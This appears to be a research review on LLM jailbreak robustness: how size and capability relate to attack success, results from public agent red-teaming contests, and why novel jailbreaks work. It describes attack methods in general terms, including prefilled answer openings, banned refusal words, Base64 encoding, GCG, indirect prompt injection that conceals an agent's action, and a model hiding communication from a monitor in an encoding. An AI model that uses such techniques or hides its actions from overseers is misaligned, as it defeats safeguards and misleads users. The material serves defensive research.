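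In these results, a larger model can appear easier to attack only because it is more capable. When the testers directly asked Qwen Chat for harmful content, the success rate rose from 13.0% at 7 billion parameters to 18.3% at 72 billion. But a quarter of the requests asked for copyrighted text, and those counted as successes only if the model reproduced it. The larger model had memorized more of the texts, and the success rate on those requests rose from 4% to 26%. Without them, the overall rate was 16.0% for the small model and 15.7% for the large one. For the other requests, Mazeika and colleagues counted any clear attempt to help, even an incompetent one, which keeps ability from distorting the comparison.

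These models are now old, and each family had only two or three sizes, none below 7 billion parameters. Two studies from 2026 include smaller models, and both found that greater size can make a model harder to attack.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked Qwen2.5 models with up to ten attempts per request. To succeed on half of the requests, GCG needed about 20 times as much computation against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Most of that increase probably comes from running a model about 15 times as large. Ready-made templates, which wrap a request in role-play or an encoding, needed only 2.8 times as much computation and still succeeded 94% of the time against the largest model.

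*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) also used published templates but tried each only once, and found that attack success fell steeply as model size increased.

| Study | Model family | Attack | Sizes (billions of parameters) | ASR at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | GCG | 7, 13, 70 | 32.5%, 30.0%, 37.5% |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | Human-written jailbreaks | 7, 13, 70 | 0.8%, 1.7%, 2.2% |
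| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | GCG, ten attempts | 0.5, 3, 7 | 99%, 81%, 73% |
| Ehghaghi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Templates, ten attempts | 0.5, 3, 7 | 99%, 98%, 94% |
| Pal | Qwen2.5 | Templates, one attempt | 0.5, 7, 72 | 70.8%, 51.2%, 12.6% |
| Pal | Llama 3.1 and 3.2 | Templates, one attempt | 1, 3, 70 | 65.6%, 53.8%, 17.4% |

Pal's results look like the strongest evidence in the table that size matters, but differences in how the models were run could explain some of the effect. The small models ran in compressed form on Pal's own setup, while the largest ran on commercial services, which may add filters and use different settings.

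Incoherent answers make this problem more serious. Small models often gave replies that neither clearly refused nor clearly helped, and the judge may have counted some of them as successes. As a stress test, Pal subtracted all such replies from the ASR. For Qwen2.5, that leaves 39.7% at 0.5 billion parameters, 38.9% at 7 billion and 11.2% at 72 billion. Almost all of the remaining drop is between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models, which is also where the setup changed. Pal acknowledges that running one model under both setups would have been the decisive check.

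In some tests, larger models are easier to attack. *JailMeter* (2026) found that small models sometimes had a lower attack success rate (ASR) because they couldn't follow complicated, multistep attacks and gave answers that were no use to the attacker. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models were in the middle of the size range: 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma. Vulnerability could peak there if models become able to follow an attack before they become good at recognising it, though differences in training could also produce a peak.

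### Comparisons across developers

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, compared seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five developers. They sent each model 250 prompts from five attack families, including role-play and obfuscation, and concluded that size did not predict robustness.

Data from seven models are too limited to settle whether size affects how hard a model is to attack. The rank correlation between size and attack success rate was −0.64, so larger models tended to be harder to attack, but the *p*-value was 0.12. With so few models, the correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.75 to pass the usual threshold of 0.05, so a moderate real effect could easily go undetected.

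The models also differed in much more than size. Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 62.0% of the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B to 29.2%, although they are about the same size. Llama-3.2-3B, at 30.8%, did far better than Mistral with less than half as many parameters. The ranking also changed when Niloy and Rahaman used a different judge. Their study is a good reason not to choose a model by its parameter count, but we can't infer from it what would happen if one developer made the same model larger.

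*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) suggests that, among small models, the amount of training text predicts resistance to attack better than model size does. Size had no significant correlation with the success of direct requests (−0.21) or human-written jailbreaks (0.09), while the number of training tokens correlated significantly with both (−0.49 and −0.52). More training text may help by itself, but newer models also tend to be trained on more text, so the correlation could partly reflect improvements in safety training.

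### How far the results reach

The strongest experiments used models much smaller than the largest ones. Howe and colleagues adversarially trained Pythia models with up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion. DeepSeek-V3, which Pal tested, has 671 billion, nearly sixty times as many as the largest Pythia model. A linear trend fitted to small models may not hold at that size. In Canale's analysis, the resources needed for adversarial training appeared to rise faster at larger sizes, although the evidence for this was weak (*p* = 0.06).

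It is often unclear what size to assign a frontier model. Google doesn't publish parameter counts for the Gemini models, so Pal had to leave them out of the plots against size. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token. Mixtral, for example, uses about 13 billion of its 47 billion. Its ASR of 41.0% in Pal's test looks poor for a model of 47 billion parameters and unremarkable for one of 13 billion.

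Frontier models also get far more varied safety training than a spam classifier that has seen a few thousand GCG strings. If size helps mainly by making that training more effective, its benefit will depend on which attacks the training includes. A proper test would train several large models of different sizes on the same safety data, leave whole families of attacks out of that data, then try those attacks on each model. Few organisations outside the leading developers could afford it.

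## Do more capable models resist attack better?

When language models attack other language models, more capable targets usually resist better, and more capable attackers succeed more often. When people attack leading models for prize money, however, a model's general capability poorly predicts how well it resists. Capability benchmark scores are available even for commercial models with undisclosed parameter counts, so this evidence covers models closer to the frontier than the experiments on size do.

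Much of the conflict disappears when comparisons account for the attacker's ability. The rest is harder to resolve because developers may put more work into safety as their models become more capable.

### Models attacking models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers were 22 open models, and the 29 targets ranged from small open models to commercial ones such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team measured the ability of attackers and targets with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 11%.

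Safety-trained models usually refuse to help with red teaming, so the team first "unlocked" the attackers by training them on about 1,500 harmful examples. As a side effect, some unlocked models answered the harmful request themselves instead of trying to get the target to answer it. More training on ordinary instructions reduced the problem, and every attacker's final MMLU-Pro score was within four points of its original score.

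The attackers used four published methods that imitate human testers. In PAIR, the attacker writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and a judge's score, and tries again. TAP works similarly but explores several lines of attack at once and drops the weakest. PAP draws on a list of persuasion strategies, and Crescendo works up to the harmful request over several turns. Each attack got 24 or 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests and needed only one success per request. For each combination of attacker and target, the team kept the best method's result.

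An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score (rank correlation above 0.84). The correlation was strongest for the social-science parts of the exam, such as psychology, and weaker for science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that attacking well depends partly on persuasion. That seems plausible, but models that do well on one part of the exam tend to do well on the others, so the correlations can't show which ability matters.

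For each target, the team also took the highest ASR that any attacker achieved. As targets became more capable, this maximum fell slowly until their exam scores reached about 62%, the strongest attacker's score, and quickly after that. A curve of this shape explained 83% of the variation between targets when the team left out four early Llama models.

The steep part of that curve is somewhat suspect because every target well above 62% was a closed commercial model, so the type of target changed at the same point as the trend. The team also tested the closed models less, to save money. It didn't run Crescendo or PAP against them and ran TAP only with the most capable attackers. Crescendo and PAP did worse than the other methods overall but relatively well against robust targets, so leaving them out may have made the commercial models look more resistant than they were.

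### The fitted curve

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap between an attacker with exam score *a* and a target with exam score *t* as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches the two ends of the scale. Going from 90% to 95% on the exam counts for as much as going from 50% to about 68%. The gap is zero when both models have the same score and negative when the target is ahead. The team then fitted a straight line for each target:

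$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta+b)}}$$

The slope *k* measures how quickly attack success changes with the gap, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The team forecast with a median line across targets, with *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. If both models score 62%, the gap is 0 and the predicted ASR is 31%. If the target scores 82% instead, the gap is about −1 and the predicted ASR drops to 7%.

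Those predictions look too low next to the paper's own fits for individual targets. Outside the four early Llama models, the paper lists coefficients for 23 targets, and 22 of them have a higher *b* than the forecast line. The median slope and intercept of the 23 fits are 1.45 and 1.23, which give much higher success rates:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR from the forecast line | ASR from the median of the 23 fits |
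|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 31% | 77% |
| 62% | 82% | −1.03 | 7% | 44% |
| 89.8% (assumed human) | 95% | −0.77 | 11% | 53% |
| 89.8% (assumed human) | 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% | 9% |

Both versions fall as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker, and the slope is positive for every target in the list. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than the success rate at any given capability gap.

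### A strong attacker hides the difference between targets

Each fitted line holds the target fixed and varies the attacker, so its slope measures how much an attacker gains from being more capable. To measure how much a target gains, we have to compare several targets against the same attacker. The next table does this with the fitted curves, using a weak attacker (Vicuna-7B, with an exam score of 21%) and the strongest one (Qwen2.5-72B, with 62%).

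| Target | Target's exam score | ASR of the weak attacker | ASR of the strong attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16% | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 59% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 27% | 94% |
| Llama 2 70B | 33% | 3% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59% | 22% | 85% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, whether more capable models resist attack better depends on the attacker. They resist the weak attacker much better, but capability makes almost no difference against the strong attacker, whose attacks nearly always work. These values come from fitted curves, not raw results, and Alibaba may not have given every size the same safety training.

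The four outliers were the three sizes of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, all much harder to attack than their exam scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was known for refusing even some harmless requests, and that Llama 3 8B appears to have gone through adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so the strong attacker succeeds on about 14% of requests against Llama 2 70B and 85% against the newer and far more capable Llama 3.1 70B.

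A developer can evidently make a mediocre model very hard to attack, at least with these methods. But some of Llama 2's resistance also made it less useful, and the fit for those models is poor.

### A forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used the forecast line to predict how often a human attacker of fixed ability would succeed as models improve. They assigned the human an MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. The predicted ASR falls from 31% against an equally capable model to 11% against one that scores 95%, and to under 1% against one that scores 99%. They conclude that manual red teaming will become less effective once models overtake people, and that developers will have to rely on automated attackers.

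The general direction may well be right, but the forecast depends on several assumptions. An exam score is a crude measure of skill at red teaming, even for models, and the team never tested people. Near the top of the exam, a few ambiguous questions could decide whether a model scores 95% or 99%, yet the forecast changes more than tenfold between those two scores. The forecast also assumes that future attacks will resemble the four in the study. TAP kept working across larger gaps than the other three, so a better method would move the curve again.

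A human attacker's ability also isn't fixed. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a human who finds a trick on one request carries it over to the next, whereas their automated attackers started afresh on each request. A human can also use a capable model as an assistant, which makes it unclear which score should go into the formula.

### Two public competitions

The best evidence about skilled human attackers comes from two contests run by Gray Swan, a company that hosts public red teaming. Both tested agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a shopping account.

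*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, also called the Agent Security Challenge. Participants tried to make an agent break its rules, for example by getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to disclose another patient's records. They could use direct or indirect prompt injection. The organisers hid the models' names. Automated judges gave the initial verdicts, and experts from the British and American government institutes ruled on appeals.

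Attacks succeeded against every model on every type of behaviour it was tested on. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions on average and indirect ones in 27.1%. The team chose 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt succeeded for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded for nearly all of them on most models.

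The later contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), covered only indirect prompt injection. Each attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and a planted message has to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Programs checked whether the agent took the action, and a language model judged whether the answer concealed it.

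| | Agent Security Challenge | Indirect prompt injection challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, of which 4 were a pilot |
| Participants | Nearly 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Correlation between GPQA score and ASR | About −0.31 | −0.31 |

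In the injection contest, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers asked companies to switch off any filters, so these rates describe the models themselves. Attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

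Gray Swan gave each company the attacks on its own models, so attacks that were novel in the contest may be known attacks for the next generation of models. Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### How well capability predicts resistance in the contests

The last row of the table uses GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions. For the Agent Security Challenge, the figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compares GPQA scores with the average success of attacks selected from the contest. The R² is 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship, but Zou and colleagues describe this one as negative, so more capable models were slightly harder to attack. The injection contest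 produced almost the same correlation, with a *p*-value of 0.3.

The institute had expected more capable systems to be more resilient but found no strong evidence that they are. It concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources spent on developing and testing them. It adds that greater capability can help an attacker. If a model understands a language or an encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, the attacker and the model can use it to communicate without the monitor understanding them.

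A correlation of −0.31 across so few models doesn't rule out much. If the institute's comparison covers the 19 models in the benchmark, the 95% interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.17. For the 13 models in the injection contest, it runs from −0.74 to 0.29. The data are compatible with no relationship and with a fairly strong one, but they do show that an exam score can't replace testing a model's resistance to attack.

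Zou and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 is about ten times as large as GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but very different robustness. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but in the injection contest, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

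Within one developer's range, more capable models sometimes resist attack better. Claude Opus 4.5 had an attack success rate of 0.5%, the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5 had 1.0%, and the small Haiku 4.5 had 1.3%. With only three models, that order could be due to chance. Haiku also ran with reasoning on and the other two ran with it off, so the models differed in more than capability.

The reasoning switch also matters for the overall correlation. Dziemian and colleagues turned reasoning off for most models but took GPQA scores from outside sources. If those scores come from models with reasoning on, they overstate the capability of the versions that people attacked, and by different amounts for different models. This kind of error usually weakens a correlation.

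### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A higher score on a safety test may mostly reflect greater general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models and correlated it with the models' results on dozens of safety tests. In about half of the safety tests, the results largely followed capability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, so a developer could advertise an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

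More capable models tended to do better on older tests of resistance to attack, which use misleading wording or typos to cause mistakes on language tasks. The correlations with capability were between 46% and 82%. On jailbreak tests, more capable models tended to do worse, with correlations of −31% for human-written templates, −43% for TAP and −28% for GCG.

Ren and colleagues found that more capable models resisted jailbreaks slightly worse, since the share of attacks that failed correlated negatively with capability. Panfilov and colleagues cite this result as agreeing with theirs, but it points in the opposite direction. With 26 models, only the TAP result is large enough to pass the usual significance threshold, so the safest reading is that capability didn't help.

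The two studies may still be compatible. Llama 3 70B, the second most capable model in Ren and colleagues' list, scores 58% on MMLU-Pro in Panfilov and colleagues' tests, which is lower than their strongest attacker's score. Most or all of the 2024 models therefore fall on the flat part of the curve, where added capability does little to protect a target from a good attacker. Differences in safety training could easily outweigh such a small effect.

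### Which explanations fit

The explanation with the most support is that some tests used limited attackers, while the contests used skilled people. The Qwen2.5 curves show that the benefit of a more capable target shrinks as the attacker gets stronger, and the people in the contests were strong attackers. In the injection contest, a practised group of the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity.

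Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded on other vulnerable models 25% to 64% of the time. The attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded on every other model 44% to 81% of the time. Easy attacks therefore distinguish robust models from weak ones much better than hard attacks do. Zou and colleagues found the same asymmetry. However, none of these studies tested people and automated attackers against the same models with the same requests and number of attempts, so the size of this effect remains unknown.

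A model's ranking can change when it is tested on a fixed list of attacks instead of by live attackers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the easiest target for live attackers, but its attack success rate on the rerun list was 45%, below Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. The list also contained more attacks developed against easily broken models, with 344 found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Opus.

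Even so, this can't explain the main disagreement. The institute's comparison used a fixed list of attacks and the injection contest used a fresh search for attacks, yet both gave a correlation of about −0.31. Panfilov and colleagues found a strong trend, although their attackers also searched afresh, adapting to each target's replies in three of the four methods.

Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts worked, while the contests reported success per attempt or per session. This choice affects how far apart models seem. If attempts were independent, an attack success rate of 0.5% per attempt would become 12% over 25 attempts, and 8.5% would become 89%. Over 1,000 attempts, both would be above 99%. But the models would stay in the same order, so the difference in counting alone wouldn't remove a strong rank correlation.

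Attempts aren't independent in practice. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and people had spread their attempts evenly, around 30 scenarios would have broken, but only 13 did. The other 24 resisted every attempt, a more impressive result than the low average suggests. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke in all 37. In the Agent Security Challenge, every model broke on every behaviour, so the worst-case score is the same for all of them and can't correlate with anything.

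Panfilov and colleagues attacked models whose exam scores ranged from about 16% up to the frontier of 2025. The contests concentrated on leading models, which are closer together in capability, and this narrower range weakens any correlation between capability and robustness. That probably accounts for part of the difference in results, but it doesn't explain why models with nearly equal GPQA scores differed so much in robustness.

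The most capable targets in Panfilov and colleagues' study may have resisted PAIR and TAP because the attacks were familiar. Both attacks date from 2023 and these targets came out in 2025, so their developers had time to train against such attacks. People in a contest can look for new ones. Publication alone didn't protect every target, though. Qwen2.5 and the later Llama models also came out after 2023, and the strong attacker broke them most of the time. The study has no attack that was new to every target, so it can't separate the effect of capability from that of familiarity.

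If the companies with the most capable models also do the most safety work, more capable models will tend to resist attack better even if capability itself has no effect. The early Llama models and Gemini 2.5 Pro are useful exceptions to this pairing. Llama 2 resisted well despite its low capability, after heavy safety training, while the highly capable Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted poorly. Both results fit the institute's view that defensive effort matters most.

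Effort is hard to measure, though, because developers rarely disclose how much computation or staff time they spend on safety. Without that information, calling a model well defended because it resisted attack makes the explanation circular. Effort also doesn't guarantee resistance. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically to resist prompt injection, yet it was among the more vulnerable models in the injection contest. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an ASR of 16% on the rerun list, against 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it had improved in both capability and training, and none of the attacks on the list had been developed against it.

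The best evidence for the institute's view comes from comparing different requests to the same model, because general capability can't explain differences in resistance between them. The institute's testers needed much more time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of harm, and companies have concentrated their defences on biology. Biology may also be easier to defend because, as the institute notes, a filter can block more when a subject has fewer harmless uses.

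## Why do novel attacks still work?

Novel attacks still work mainly because a model can understand far more kinds of input than its safety training covered. Developers defend against particular attacks, and the resulting resistance often doesn't carry over to attacks that work differently. Researchers have proposed several overlapping causes, none of which explains every attack. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) described the reasons as insufficiently understood, and *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) concluded that jailbreaks interfere with a model at several stages rather than exploiting one shared loophole.

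### Goals that pull in different directions

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the two best-known causes. One is competing objectives. Developers train an assistant to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt in which avoiding harm means doing badly at the other two.

One such attack tells the model to open its answer with a cheerful phrase. The instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. In ordinary text, a refusal almost never follows an opening like that, so the model goes on to help. Another attack bans the words that refusals usually contain.

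To test this explanation, the team kept the form of each attack and changed the part that was supposed to make it work. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. On GPT-4, the cheerful opening worked for 22% of requests and a plain greeting for 6%. Banning the usual words of refusal worked for 25%, while rules that instead encouraged an apology worked for none. With so few requests, the first difference (seven successes against two) could be luck, but the second (eight against none) is more convincing.

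Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training objective. OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, balanced the preference score against staying close to the starting model and predicting ordinary text well. It therefore partly rewarded the model for continuing text in the usual way. This can't fully explain the conflict under Anthropic's 2022 method, where the penalty for drifting from the starting model was negligible. The reward for helpfulness is a more likely source there.

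Dai and colleagues tried to manage the conflict by training two models in place of a single preference model. A reward model *R* scores helpfulness, and a cost model *C* gives harmful answers a score above zero. Ideally, the assistant would solve

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[R(y,x)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

where θ stands for the assistant's parameters. Nobody can guarantee that for every answer, so the team limited the average cost instead. During training, the price of harm rises when the average is over the limit and falls when it is under. This keeps helpfulness from swamping safety on typical prompts, but an attack that is rare or absent in the training prompts hardly moves an average.

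Developers can train a model to resist one kind of attack and still leave it open to others. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, every role-play attack failed on Anthropic's Claude v1.3, while the most effective one succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4. The researchers point to evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role-play, which its staff had found to work as an attack in 2022. The training also led Claude to refuse a harmless question placed inside the same role-play. It didn't protect Claude against other kinds of attack, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded.

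Competing objectives explain why a model errs towards helping, but not why training didn't resolve the conflict between them. If the preference model had given harmful answers low scores in every kind of role-play, the attacker would have had no conflict to exploit. Scoring them low reliably requires training data that covers those situations.

### Inputs that safety training never reached

The other cause Wei and colleagues propose is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining does. If pretraining covers a kind of input that safety training doesn't, the model can understand the request and follow it without any learned tendency to refuse.

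The main example is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A large model learns the encoding during pretraining and can follow instructions written in it, but safety training in 2023 probably included few or no examples in Base64.

An encoded attack has to pass two hurdles, because the model must decode the request and then fail to refuse it. Let *d* be the chance that it decodes the request, and *r* the chance that it refuses a request it has decoded. Then

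$$\mathrm{ASR} = d\,(1-r)$$

Suppose a small model decodes 5% of encoded requests and refuses half of those, so the attack succeeds 2.5% of the time. If a larger model decodes 90% and refuses 60% of those, the attack succeeds 36% of the time, even though the larger model refuses a greater share of what it decodes. Decoding improves with pretraining, but the refusal rate improves only if developers add encoded examples to the training data or if refusals learned on plain text carry over. If a still larger model decodes nearly everything but refuses 98% of it, the success rate falls back to about 2%. This rise and fall would fit the finding in *JailBound* that mid-sized models were the most vulnerable.

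The classic case is a comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in spring 2023. Researchers labelled each answer by hand as a refusal, on-topic, or unclear. An unclear answer usually meant that the model hadn't understood the prompt.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo complied | GPT-3.5 Turbo unclear | GPT-4 complied | GPT-4 unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 3% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Request in Base64 | 0% | 47% | 9% | 3% |
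| Request and answer in Base64 | 3% | 91% | 34% | 0% |
| Most effective role-play prompt | 97% | 0% | 75% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted attacks encoded in Base64 because it couldn't read them, while GPT-4 was vulnerable because it could. GPT-3.5 Turbo understood role-play attacks well, but refused them less often than GPT-4 did.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 differed in more than size. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so some of the improvement on role-play probably came from safety training. The Base64 result is easier to interpret, because safety training doesn't explain why a model can't read an encoding. GPT-4 had a similar limitation with ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter by thirteen places. When requests came in ROT13, 62% of its answers were unclear, and Wei and colleagues warned that a successor able to read the cipher might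 be open to the same attack.

In *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), answers to requests in ciphers and rare languages were much less useful to an attacker than the low refusal rates suggested, probably because the encoding reduced the quality of the answers. The paper notes that such attacks may become a greater threat as models get better at these encodings and languages.

Attackers can combine techniques in ways that safety training didn't cover. The most effective attack in *Jailbroken* combined several simple techniques and succeeded on 94% of the original requests to GPT-4 and 93% of 317 new ones that the researchers hadn't seen while designing it. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 triples, so a developer can train a model against every technique and still leave most combinations untried. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found a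 similar pattern in OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. One technique worked in one of seven harm categories and combinations worked in up to five, though the test used only 70 prompts.

The two causes are hard to tell apart in practice. *Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 34 published attacks by main mechanism. It puts eight in a class that relies on the model's helpfulness and three in a class that exploits weak spots such as ciphers and other languages. An attack that disguises the request as code is in the first class, though it could as easily belong in the second. The largest class, with nine attacks, uses a model's probabilities or gradients to search for input that works. Many of these searches target the first words of the answer.

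### Refusals that depend on the opening words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes how a model begins its response, so the opening words matter more than they should. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers then took the base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, and forced its answers to start with a short refusal phrase. This reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Google's Gemma 7B base model, the share fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Both models had learned from pretraining alone that a refusal is rarely followed by help, so a developer can make a model look safe by changing little besides how its answers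 begin.

To see whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the team fed harmful answers to the safety-trained models and their base versions, and measured at each token how far the two sets of predictions diverged. They diverged sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. For a harmful answer *h* to a request *x*, the probability splits into two parts:

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

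where *h*<sub>1</sub> is the first token and *h*<sub>>1</sub> is everything after it. Suppose training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer now has a probability of 0.0009, which looks excellent in a test. An attacker who can fix the first token raises it to 0.9.

Ordinary training is unlikely to change the second factor. People who write demonstrations don't start a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for answers it wrote itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets little practice recovering from one.

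Several attacks that look unrelated work by getting the model to begin its answer with something other than a refusal. Some interfaces let a user write the start of the model's answer. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 7B Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time. GCG searches for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. Sampling many answers at unusual settings can also produce one that, by chance, doesn't begin with a refusal.

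To fix this, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat to refuse even after it had started a harmful answer. They built 256 examples, mostly from requests in the 2022 red-teaming data, in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows. Half of the time, they left out the harmful start. They also included harmless instructions, paired with the model's original answers, to keep the model useful.

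| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, two sets of requests | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, two sets of requests | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The repair reduced the model's usefulness only slightly, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. The top two rows measure resistance to a known attack, because the repair trained the model on almost exactly that attack, in which the attacker supplies the start of an answer. GCG, which was absent from the recovery examples, still succeeded nearly one time in five. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the repair might defeat it.

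Later work has extended the effect of safety training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, a model's internal signal of harm stays readable far into a harmful answer and even grows clearer. The model evidently has the information it needs to stop but doesn't normally act on it. In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described current safety training as shallow. Its method makes a model assess the request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect of training across the assessment.

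Shallow refusal explains why a model continues a harmful answer once it has begun one, but it can't explain every novel attack. If the model doesn't treat a request as harmful, nothing prompts it to open with a refusal.

### When reasoning models decide

Tests on open models suggest that reasoning models often decide very early whether to comply with a request, even though in principle they have time to notice an attack before they answer.

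In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four such models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether a model would eventually refuse, using only the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one prompt that the model refused and one that it complied with, the classifier gave the refused prompt the higher refusal score 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the signal came from how the model had processed the prompt.

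They also cut chains of thought short and let the model continue from the cut several times. If a share *q* of the continuations end in refusal, the quantity

$$4q(1-q)$$

is 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. Its average was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the reasoning. If every chain were alike, 0.2 would mean that about 95% of continuations agreed. Switching reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and no model became better both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones.

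Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision can be reasonable because some requests are obvious. The reasoning can still matter, too. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each chain. The answers varied much less within a chain than between chains, so the chain did affect the outcome.

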